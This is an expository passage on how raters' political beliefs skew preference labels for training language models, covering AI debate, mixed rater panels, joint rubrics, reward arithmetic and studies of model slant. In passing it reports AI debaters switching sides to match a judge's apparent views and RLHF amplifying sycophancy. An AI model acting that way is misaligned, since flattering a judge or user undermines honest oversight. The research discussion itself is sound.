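In debate, the procedure that most interested Irving and Askell, an AI system argues the opposing case so that raters don't have to imagine it themselves. This could lower a rater's β by supplying facts and objections that the rater lacked. A developer could instead have raters from both political sides judge each answer. A mixed panel can work even if every rater stays as biased as before, because opposite biases may cancel out.

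### COVID-19 claims before and after a debate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with opposing beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68, half with mainstream scientific views and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Participants judged factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

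Participants first marked a claim as true or false. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question either one. In the comparison procedure, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was right about half the time. Consultancy resembles reading one confident, one-sided chatbot answer. Participants then judged the claim again. They could not open the sources the AI cited. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements before and after the debate or consultancy.

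| Participants | Debate | Consultancy | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, while a lone adviser made mainstream participants less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The final difference between debate and a lone adviser was therefore larger for mainstream participants. It was statistically significant for them but not for sceptics (p = 0.2).

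When a lone adviser argued against their correct first judgement, mainstream participants kept it 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. This difference may not be reliable, because a test of whether the procedure's effect depended on participants' beliefs was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong first answers that participants had given with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those they had given with high confidence. A rater with strong convictions about the death penalty is more like the participants who were highly confident.

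### What the COVID-19 results leave uncertain

Rahman and colleagues did not randomly assign people to consultancy or debate. All 68 participants did consultancies, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Some of the 10-point difference could therefore come from practice or from better judges. Participants were only slightly more accurate at the start of the debates, so those selected probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but careful readers may learn more from any argument.

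The two groups also began with nearly equal accuracy, although the researchers had selected them for opposite beliefs. Opposite biases could still produce equal accuracy if, for example, mainstream participants wrongly accepted claims that make masks look effective about as often as sceptics wrongly rejected them. To measure β, researchers would have to compare each group's judgments of claims that suited its beliefs with its judgments of claims that didn't.

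Every claim had a known answer, so the results apply more to questions like what causes global warming than to questions like whether the state should execute murderers. Each debate session also took about 11 minutes, which is a long time to spend on one preference label.

### Debate when beliefs are weak

A newer experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had each person judge only one case. It used ten scientific topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then judged a more specific claim, before and after the AI systems argued.

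Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy on the specific claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose by 16 points. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

The changes in people's answers are better evidence for debate. The published percentages imply that people who read a debate corrected 35% of their wrong answers (19 of 54) and abandoned only 11% of their right ones (4 of 38). People with a single adviser corrected 41% of their wrong answers but abandoned 44% of their right ones, so the adviser changed their minds without making them more accurate.

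After a debate, people with a mistaken general belief corrected their wrong answers about as often as people with a sound one (13 of 36 compared with 6 of 18). The first group still finished with fewer answers right, 44% compared with 70%, but debate had narrowed the gap from 42 points to 26.

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people have weak beliefs. They explain that topics people feel strongly about, such as politically divisive ones, often lack an agreed answer to measure accuracy against. Someone who learns that supersonic airliners once flew loses very little by admitting the mistake, but an opponent of the death penalty who accepts that executions deter murder may have to defend their position on different grounds.

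### AI judges with human beliefs

If AI systems could imitate raters with different beliefs, a developer could run debates without paying people to judge them. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their participants' backgrounds and views on COVID-19. After a debate, these AI judges were correct up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

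But the personas imitated people poorly. After a debate, they agreed with the people they copied on 66.1% of the claims, about as often as GPT-4o did with no persona (67.9%). A developer therefore couldn't use them to predict how sceptical raters would respond to a debate. The researchers also tested climate claims, again with AI judges only, and found debate more robust than a single adviser, who could badly mislead the judge when wrong.

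Other models responded differently to an assigned belief. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold mistaken beliefs, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, but the same instruction to Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a rise from 3.5% to 20.2% with debate. The instructions also told the models to change their minds if given strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) simulated jurors with 20 models and found that a juror's assigned ideology strongly affected how severely it judged a defendant. Giving an AI judge a political outlook can therefore create an agreement effect that was not there before.

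### Debaters with leanings of their own

Debate is fair only if the debaters argue both sides equally well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using 145 questions with no agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question repeatedly to find out which side each model normally took. The models then argued both sides before an AI judge, and all four were more persuasive on the side they normally took.

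Yet a second AI judge, which compared single arguments without information about who wrote them, rated those against a model's usual side as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence. Arguments that were better by these criteria were often less persuasive.

The first judge's own leaning might explain this. When the debaters prepared their arguments simultaneously, the judge favoured the same side of a given question about 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the judge usually shared the debaters' views, its preference for arguments it agreed with would look like better arguing by the debaters. One side of a question may also be easier to defend.

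The experiment had no human judges, so it is unclear whether people would respond the same way. If they did, a model that leaned towards abolishing the death penalty would make that side more convincing, and its slant could pass into the preference labels. Choosing debaters from two companies might not prevent this, because the Americans in Westwood's study saw a left slant in most companies' models.

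When Carro and colleagues described the judge's outlook to a model and let it choose its side, it often switched to the one the judge seemed to favour. Developers should assign the sides themselves and tell debaters nothing about the rater's politics. The AI judge also tended to favour whichever debater spoke second, so both debaters should prepare each round at the same time.

Style of argument is harder to control. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative styles moved people's verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

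Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) give a theoretical reason for caution about opposing advocates. In their model of a court, each party offers an interpretation of the evidence. An extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does, and the court's decisions are biased towards the party whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. AI debaters that earn the same reward for any win would not have this incentive to exaggerate, but a developer might create it by rewarding them for how far they move a rater's score.

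### Debate about the death penalty

Two answers with opposite slants give a rater both sides of the case, and a debate adds rebuttals and a chance to ask questions. The students in the 1979 death penalty experiment had read criticisms of the studies on both sides, yet whether they agreed with a study's conclusion still strongly affected their ratings.

That result can be consistent with the gains from debate on COVID-19 claims. Rahman's participants had to decide whether a claim was true, which a new fact can settle. The 1979 students were judging the quality of a study, so they could accept the same facts and weigh them differently. A rater judging an argument about executions can do the same.

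Research on controversial issues is modestly encouraging. According to a 2026 review by Carro and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2024) had people read AI-written debates between several personas. The debates changed people's beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, but gave some protection to people strongly prone to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits one's beliefs.

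On a question of values such as the death penalty, the developer also shouldn't use the rater's verdict on who won the debate as the label, because it could simply reflect the rater's own opinion. It would be safer to have raters read the debate first and then score each answer's sources, coverage and reasoning. Raters who have seen a strong objection to an answer can check whether the answer deals with it, even if they agree with the answer's conclusion.

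A reversed-conclusion experiment could test this use of debate. Half the raters would read a debate before rating an answer, and researchers would compare β in the two groups. It would need about as many people as the proposed test of rubrics.

### How opposite biases cancel

Raters on a mixed panel don't need to be as impartial, because their opposing biases can cancel out. In the earlier example, answer A, for abolition, deserves a 4 and answer B, against it, deserves a 4.5. A rater who opposes the death penalty adds one point to A and scores the answers 5 and 4.5. A supporter adds one point to B and scores them 4 and 5.5. The averages are 4.5 for A and 5 for B, so B leads by the half point it deserves.

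This works because the two raters are equally biased. If the supporter had no bias, both averages would be 4.5 and B's advantage would disappear. In some of the experiments that Ditto and colleagues collected, one side was far more biased than the other, so a panel with equal numbers from each party can still favour one side on a particular topic.

Preference labels lose some of the benefit because they record which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. In the example, one rater chooses A and the other chooses B, which leaves a tie. If a third rater breaks the tie according to their own belief, the label depends on which side has two raters on the panel. A panel of two or four raters could leave such a pair tied, though it costs more than a single rater.

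Balancing a panel politically can do harm when a question has a factual answer. In the earlier example about global warming, informed raters scored the accurate answer 4 points above its reversed version, and sceptics scored it 2 points below. A panel with equal numbers of each would score the accurate answer only 1 point higher on average. If two thirds of the panel were sceptics, the answers would tie. A developer needs raters who check the evidence on such questions, whatever their politics.

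### Jurors from opposing parties

In Sweden, political parties appoint lay jurors, and the Gothenburg District Court assigns them to cases at random. In *Politics in the Courtroom*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2019) used this random assignment to measure directly how a panel's politics affect its verdicts. Panels with jurors from the far-right party convicted young defendants and those with distinctly Arabic-sounding names substantially more often than other panels did. In cases with a female victim, convictions were markedly more common when the panel had jurors from the far-left party.

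Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the cases explain these results, but it doesn't show which verdicts were right. Jurors from the two parties also affected different kinds of case, so adding a far-left juror to a panel with a far-right one might do little to help a defendant with an Arabic-sounding name. For AI ratings, a developer would need to balance raters by their views on the topic, since party membership is only a rough guide to those views.

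Anwar and colleagues also found that jurors from both the far-left and far-right parties drew more centrist jurors towards their positions, sometimes enough to affect the outcome. Other jurors changed their votes when it made no difference to the verdict, apparently to make the decision unanimous. A unanimous rating from a mixed panel may likewise hide disagreement. Developers can capture that disagreement by recording each rater's judgement before discussion begins.

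Recruiting people as representatives of a side could make them more partisan. *Role Induced Bias in Court* describes an experiment in which people played a prosecutor or defence lawyer and later predicted the court's ruling. They remained biased towards their side after leaving the role, even when they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. Raters who know a developer picked them for supporting the death penalty might start to act as advocates for it. Asking about their views in a separate survey, without explaining how the panel was chosen, would reduce that risk.

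### When discussion corrects mistakes and when the majority prevails

In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 127 people judged a claim after reading a debate and then discussed it in small online groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, though the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy was 62.2% after the discussion. Few people changed their answers, and about as many switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Combining people's separate votes gave better results than having them talk.

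The researchers could study the majority's influence more closely in panels of AI judges, because they controlled what each judge believed. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time during discussion, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and overall accuracy fell.

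In the three-judge panels without a consensus rule, judges who were alone in their answer gave up a correct one more often (25.8% of the time) than they corrected a wrong one (17.7%). The pattern reversed when panels combined different models with different personas, with lone judges giving up correct answers 18.7% of the time and correcting wrong ones 25.8% of the time. In diverse panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

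Diversity may help because judges who reason differently make different mistakes and can catch one another's. But the diverse panels differed in both models and personas, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It also doesn't show that political diversity would have the same effect on people.

Earlier studies of people are fairly encouraging about factual questions. Carro and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Becker, Porter and Centola in which social influence made politically biased groups more accurate and less polarised. They also cite Baccini and colleagues (2023), who found that the effect of bias on a group's accuracy depends on how strong the bias is, and that small groups are more likely to reach the truth than large ones.

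Discussion is most likely to correct a rating when one rater has found something the others can check. A rater who opens a source and sees that an answer has misquoted the murder rate can show the page to the rest of the panel. If raters disagree about whether any murderer deserves to die, nobody can show the others a source that settles it, and the minority has little with which to resist the majority. Raters could still use discussion to point out objections that others had missed, then record their final scores privately.

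### Rating criteria that opponents write together

Opponents can also agree on how to judge an answer before they see it. Scientists do something similar in adversarial collaboration, where researchers who disagree design a test together. Because both sides accepted the method in advance, neither can easily dismiss an unwelcome result by faulting the method.

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversarial collaboration between two camps of researchers who disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. AI models sorted the camps' rival claims and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and registered two experiments before collecting data. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority in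 their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in how confident they were about the main hypotheses. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ordinary research would have brought their views just as close.

A developer could ask supporters and opponents of the death penalty to write a rubric in this way. Each side would probably insist on its own main concerns, so the rubric would be less likely to require a mention of wrongful convictions but not of victims' families. Before rating began, the two sides could choose pairs of answers that reached opposite conclusions but seemed equally good to both sides. They could also agree on how large a difference in scores between paired answers would mean that the rubric needed revision. The rubric's writers should not rate answers themselves, because they might continue to argue for their side.

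Agreement on criteria would not settle the moral question. Mellers and colleagues had data that could change the researchers' minds, but no experiment can establish whether a murderer deserves to die. The two sides might also agree by dropping every criterion they found difficult. Raters using the resulting rubric would check sources and topics but not whether the reasoning is sound, which is the judgment their beliefs probably influence most.

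For factual questions, the evidence should determine which answer is accurate, and neither side should have a veto. A developer writing criteria about global warming could still ask sceptics in advance which measurements they would accept as a fair test. Raters who had agreed to a temperature record would find it harder to reject an answer for relying on it.

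## How a remaining bias passes into a trained model

Rubrics, instructions, debate and mixed panels may reduce the agreement effect, but nobody has shown that any of them removes it when people rate AI answers. Even a small residual bias can matter, because training can turn a slight majority among the preference labels into a strong tendency in the model.

### From raters to a reward gap

Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. With the agreement effect included, it becomes:

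probability of preferring A = σ(difference in quality + β × difference in agreement)

σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 62% and 2 gives 88%. β is now measured on the same scale as the total instead of in points on a rating form. The formula needs no separate noise term because a probability already allows for noise.

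Suppose answer A argues for abolishing the death penalty, answer B argues for keeping it, and the two are equally good, so only agreement affects the choice. Suppose also that β is 0.5 for every rater. A rater who opposes the death penalty agrees with A and not with B, so the total is +0.5 and the rater chooses A 62.2% of the time. For a rater who supports the death penalty, the total is −0.5 and the rater chooses A 37.8% of the time. The 62.2% figure reflects slightly less bias than the 64% implied by the partisan-bias experiments.

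If 70% of the rater pool opposes the death penalty and 30% supports it, A wins 0.7 × 62.2% + 0.3 × 37.8% = 54.9% of the comparisons. An ordinary reward model has no information about who gave each label, so it can fit A's lead only by giving A a higher reward. The reward gap that produces a 54.9% win rate is ln(0.549 / 0.451), or about 0.20.

Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of this gap but would not shrink it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which traces a bias through each stage of training, reaches the same conclusion.

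### From a reward gap to a slanted model

During training, developers subtract from the reward the penalty for moving away from the starting model, multiplied by a coefficient of their choosing. (Papers often write this coefficient as β too, but it has nothing to do with the agreement weight.) If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the result for two slants is:

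new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(reward gap ÷ coefficient)

Suppose the model began by favouring abolition half the time, or at odds of 1 to 1. With a coefficient of 0.1, the exponent is about 0.197 ÷ 0.1, or nearly 2, and the odds become 7.1 to 1, so the trained model favours abolition about 88% of the time. Although 30% of the raters supported the other side and it won 45% of the comparisons, it appears in only 12% of the trained model's answers.

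The coefficient determines how much the majority gains. At 1, this model would favour abolition 54.9% of the time, the same share as in the labels. At 0.2 the figure is 73%, and at 0.05 it is 98%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the coefficient by that constant. The coefficient is therefore a poor guide to amplification unless the scale of the rewards is also known.

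Training amplifies real differences in quality in the same way, as intended. Answer B would overcome the majority's bias if it were better by slightly more than 0.2 on the logistic scale, which means unbiased raters would prefer it in about 55% of comparisons.

The effect also depends on the starting model. If it favours abolition only 5% of the time, the same reward gap raises that to 27%, not 88%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change is proportional to the share of the starting model's answers that show it multiplied by the share that don't. Training therefore amplifies a behaviour little if the starting model almost always or almost never shows it.

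Their proof also shows that average rewards can mislead. Under a weak push towards high rewards, a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it get higher rewards on average. Under a strong push, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can reverse this effect. A developer who checks only the average reward for each slant could miss the reversal.

Shapira and colleagues tested the link between rewards and behaviour on questions where the user had stated something false. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more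 common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

### When a balanced pool fails

The table below applies the same arithmetic to different rater pools. Each row assumes two equally good answers, a starting model that favours abolition half the time and a coefficient of 0.1. "Opponents" and "supporters" are raters who oppose or support the death penalty.

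| Opponents and supporters | Opponents' β | Supporters' β | Comparisons won by A | Reward gap | Trained model favours abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.9% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 70% and 30% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 56.1% | 0.25 | 92% |
| 100% and 0% | 0.5 | – | 62.2% | 0.50 | 99% |

An instruction that halved every rater's bias would still leave the model favouring abolition 73% of the time. Balancing the rater pool works better when both sides are equally biased, because their choices then cancel exactly.

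If only one side is biased, however, a balanced pool does worse than the lopsided pool in the first row. Bullock's experiment on health care found a milder imbalance in bias between the two sides.

Political balance among raters also can't correct a mistake that both sides make. Suppose unbiased raters would favour an accurate answer by 0.3 on the logistic scale, but everyone in the pool holds the same misconception, which adds 0.5 to the false answer. The false answer then leads by 0.2, and the trained model gives it about 88% of the time, whatever the raters' politics. Shapira and colleagues call the source of this error "self-agreement". They conjecture, but did not test, that it is worst when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do, because the rater then always shares the user's belief.

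A balanced pool of raters also does not remove a slant that the starting model already has. If the model favoured abolition 70% of the time before training, a reward gap of zero leaves it at 70%.

### Training on known mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how lopsided labels affect a trained model. They chose 200 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed, and treated each party's most common answer as its opinion. They then trained three open models on 11 training sets, in which the share of Democratic opinions rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

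Every model first learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Some then went through direct preference optimisation with a coefficient of 0.1, as in the worked example. Their answers were then 16 to 18 percentage points more lopsided than the training data, averaged over the unequal mixtures that contained both parties' opinions. That average could not have exceeded 25 points, because a model can at most side with one party every time. When the last stage was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, the excess ranged from almost nothing to 13 points.

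The formula predicts even more amplification than this. If 70% of the labels are for one party's answer, the reward gap is about 0.85, and a coefficient of 0.1 would push the model to give that party's answer nearly 100% of the time. On average, the models fell short of that, so real training probably stops before it reaches the ideal solution.

Some of the measured amplification also comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues counted only each model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 55% probability on every two-option question would count as siding with Democrats every time. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, the amplification shrank for every training method but did not disappear.

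The models were trained on half of the questions, each in 25 reworded versions. On the other half, they also moved towards the majority party, though usually by less than its share of the training data. Opinions in preference labels can therefore affect a model's answers to questions that raters never saw, but less strongly. Adding general training material did not remove the amplification, which matters because opinion questions may be only a small part of a preference dataset, as they were for InstructGPT.

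Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering still followed the majority, but roughly in proportion to its share, with little or no amplification. Many current models reason before they answer, so a figure like 88% may be too high for them. The comparison is imperfect because another AI model had written the reasoning in the training examples to fit answers the researchers had already chosen.

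Liu and colleagues also tried to remove slants they had created. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples did this reliably, but direct preference optimisation on balanced preference pairs left slanted models close to where they had started, as the formula predicts. Undoing a strong slant took a clear majority of labels from the opposing party.

A slant can also pass from one model to another. The researchers had slanted models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including one of school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination tested, the smaller model moved towards the politics of the slanted model. If a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model, the new model could therefore take on the opinions of that company's raters.

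These experiments used no raters. Each label followed a party's most common answer, as if β were extremely large and the answers never differed in quality. Real labels are probably much less lopsided.

### Pairs that take the same side

An agreement effect can occur only when the two answers in a pair have different slants. If both favour abolishing the death penalty, a rater's opinion of it gives neither an advantage.

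In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that this is common in real preference data. They trained four open models and tracked their answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. An AI judge classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the training examples. On immigration, training on real chatbot conversations raised one model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training on a set of machine-written examples left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supporting answer by 15 points.

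The researchers then trained the models on two widely used preference datasets, one of them HH-RLHF. They describe the further changes as minimal, although support on climate change rose by 27 points with one method. In most pairs in these datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed mainly in style, tone or length.

Bhatia and colleagues tested a stronger contrast by having a model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the labels favoured support, direct preference optimisation raised one model's support on immigration by 53 points. When the labels favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards it, because it had started with few opposing answers. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, barely changed the model in either case.

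Weakening the penalty let PPO change the model more, as the formula predicts. But Bhatia and colleagues report the opposite for direct preference optimisation, where a smaller coefficient produced less change. The formula describes training that has reached its optimum, and a short run may behave differently. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of a bias than its exact size.

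A developer can estimate how much rater bias could affect its model by counting the preference pairs in which the two answers take opposite sides of a disputed question. If there are few such pairs, even strongly biased raters will have little effect on the model's slant.

### Models trained on different groups of raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate AI answers to prompts about gender, and separated the ratings by politics. Conservatives tended to rate the same answers higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. An AI judge scored the models trained on liberals' ratings about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on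 conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010). Its toxicity scores for the two sets of models did not differ significantly.

A difference between groups of raters can thus carry over into a trained model. But this difference may not come from raters favoring answers they agree with, because liberals and conservatives may mean different things by "emotional awareness". Ali and colleagues also did not measure whether the models' political opinions differed.

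In a small exploratory experiment, researchers tested whether opinions might pass into a model through conversations with no political content. For each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), they took about 600 preference pairs from raters' everyday conversations with chatbots. They trained a separate copy of a very small language model on each country's pairs with direct preference optimisation, then compared the four models' answers to international survey questions with public opinion in each country.

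No model matched its own raters' country reliably better than it matched the others. The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better, and the Chilean and Mexican models slightly worse, but all four differences could be due to chance. The researchers found small differences in style, such as more colons from the American model and more question marks from the British one.

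This is roughly what the formula predicts, because everyday answers rarely take opposite sides of a political question, so β has little effect. The experiment also can't rule out a hidden transfer of opinions, because the training sets were tiny and the starting model's existing opinions may have outweighed any effect of the labels.

### Reward models that lean without political labels

A political slant in a model does not prove that its raters were slanted. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), an early study, shows why. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. Three open reward models trained on human preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher rewards on average.

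Raters' opinions could have caused that lean. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only on true and false statements, starting from language models that had not been trained on human preference data. The statements came from four datasets covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. The researchers removed the few political examples they found. They tried each dataset with three sizes of model, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher.

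This training data included no human choices between political answers, so raters' politics can't easily explain the result. The researchers also considered whether false statements and right-leaning ones might share wording patterns, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model that counted short sequences of words reproduced the lean for the everyday facts, but not for the other three datasets.

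Accuracy might explain part of the left lean. A reward model that has learned to favour true statements should score a statement that accepts the evidence on global warming above one that denies it. But the models trained on facts leaned furthest left on labour unions, where many disagreements are about values.

On the death penalty, reward models trained on human preferences gave higher rewards to left-leaning statements, while those trained on facts gave higher rewards to right-leaning ones, as calculated from the researchers' regression. Human labels may have pushed the rewards to the left on this topic, but the two kinds of reward model started from different language models, which could also explain the difference.

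Fulay and colleagues did not establish the source of the lean. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, identified pretraining as one likely source. Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text in pretraining, and the reward model keeps some of what that model learned.

They demonstrated this with reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. One test question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier comparison looked at two reward models that one developer had trained on the same labels. The one built from Llama scored forms of "Freedom" highest, and the one built from Gemma scored forms of "Love" highest. More generally, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words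 about relationships lower. The original language models differed in the same way.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical labels and settings. The gap narrowed during training, but largely closing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many pairs. The study did not measure left-right political lean, so it doesn't fully explain the lean that Fulay and colleagues found. But it shows that two companies could buy the same labels from the same raters and end up with reward models that favour different values.

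How a study measures opinions also affects which way a reward model seems to lean. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions.

Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if each reward model were a population answering the survey, and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The closest matches were people from the South and people with less formal education, which would be unexpected if the models simply leaned left. Yet Fulay and colleagues had found that two of the seven models lean left.

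The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67, possibly because the method compares whole distributions of answers. A group whose members disagree will resemble a reward model that scores the options almost equally, even if the two favour different options. People with more extreme ideologies were among the poorer matches, which fits this explanation. Neither Elle nor Fulay and colleagues compared the reward models with the people who had supplied their labels, so neither study can show whether a reward model resembles its raters.

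### How much of a slant comes from raters

None of these studies measures what share of a model's slant comes from raters, pretraining, guidelines or other training. The evidence does show that each of the last three could produce a slant even without biased raters.

Pretraining can shape a model's political positions before raters judge any of its answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three families of open models and found 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content in the pretraining data as in the data for later stages. The political balance of the training data correlated strongly with the positions of most of the models before any preference training. Later stages can change those positions. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and others in which models tended to lean further right before fine-tuning and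 moved left afterwards. Because fine-tuning can include example answers and company guidelines as well as raters' labels, that shift doesn't measure raters' politics.

Training can also change a model's political answers by accident. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, such as summarising and classifying text, significantly changed models' scores on political tests. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers became very different from the original model's, but they usually changed in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side. A political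 shift after preference training therefore doesn't prove that the labels contained political opinions.

The effect of company guidelines is harder to separate from that of the raters themselves, because both act through the same labels. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight models between 19 and 39 points to the left on a scale from −100 to 100. The eighth, Grok, scored about 8 points to the right, which was indistinguishable from zero. xAI's instructions to its tutors may have contributed to that difference, but its pretraining data and methods may differ too. In Westwood's study, which used another measure, American participants ranked xAI's models as the second most left-leaning.

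On present evidence, raters' opinions probably account for less of a typical model's slant than pretraining and example answers do, because the two answers in an ordinary preference pair seldom take opposite sides. On a particular question, raters' opinions could account for most of the slant if many pairs contained opposing answers, the rater pool leaned one way and the penalty was weak. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* concludes that the size of such effects in real systems "remains to be measured".

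A developer could use the formula to measure how much of a model's slant came from preference training. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the final slant is the starting model's slant plus the effect of preference training. Suppose a model favours abolition 60% of the time before preference training and 90% afterwards. Its log-odds rise from 0.4 to 2.2, so preference training supplied about four fifths of the final slant. That share combines the effect of the raters' opinions with the effects of the guidelines, real differences in quality and whatever the reward model inherited from pretraining.

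To isolate the raters' effect, the developer could have opponents and supporters of the death penalty label the same pairs under the same guidelines, then train one model on each group's labels from the same starting point. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance. Any difference in slant between the two models beyond that variation would have to come from the raters. Ali and colleagues trained models on separate groups' ratings in much the same way, but measured emotional awareness and toxicity instead of slant.

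## Correcting for rater beliefs in the data

A developer can also accept that raters are biased and adjust the raters' labels before training. This doesn't require raters to set aside their beliefs, but the developer needs a way to estimate how much those beliefs affected each label. The best-studied system of this kind is used on ratings of fact-checks rather than AI answers.

### The Community Notes formula

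Community Notes is a feature of X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the same requirement for notes on Meta's platforms.

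The formula comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the feature's original name:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)

The rater term is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful. The positions of raters and notes lie on a single viewpoint axis. A program works out these positions from the ratings, without any data on the raters' politics, by placing people who rate the same notes alike close together. The product of a rater's position and a note's position raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term is the approval that the other parts of the formula don't explain. In the earlier formula for a rater's judgement, the note term corresponds to quality and the product to β × agreement.

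### Four raters and two notes

Suppose four people rate two notes on a post about the death penalty. Three oppose the death penalty and one supports it, and their past ratings place the opponents at +1 and the supporter at −1. The overall mean is 0.5 and every rater term is 0.

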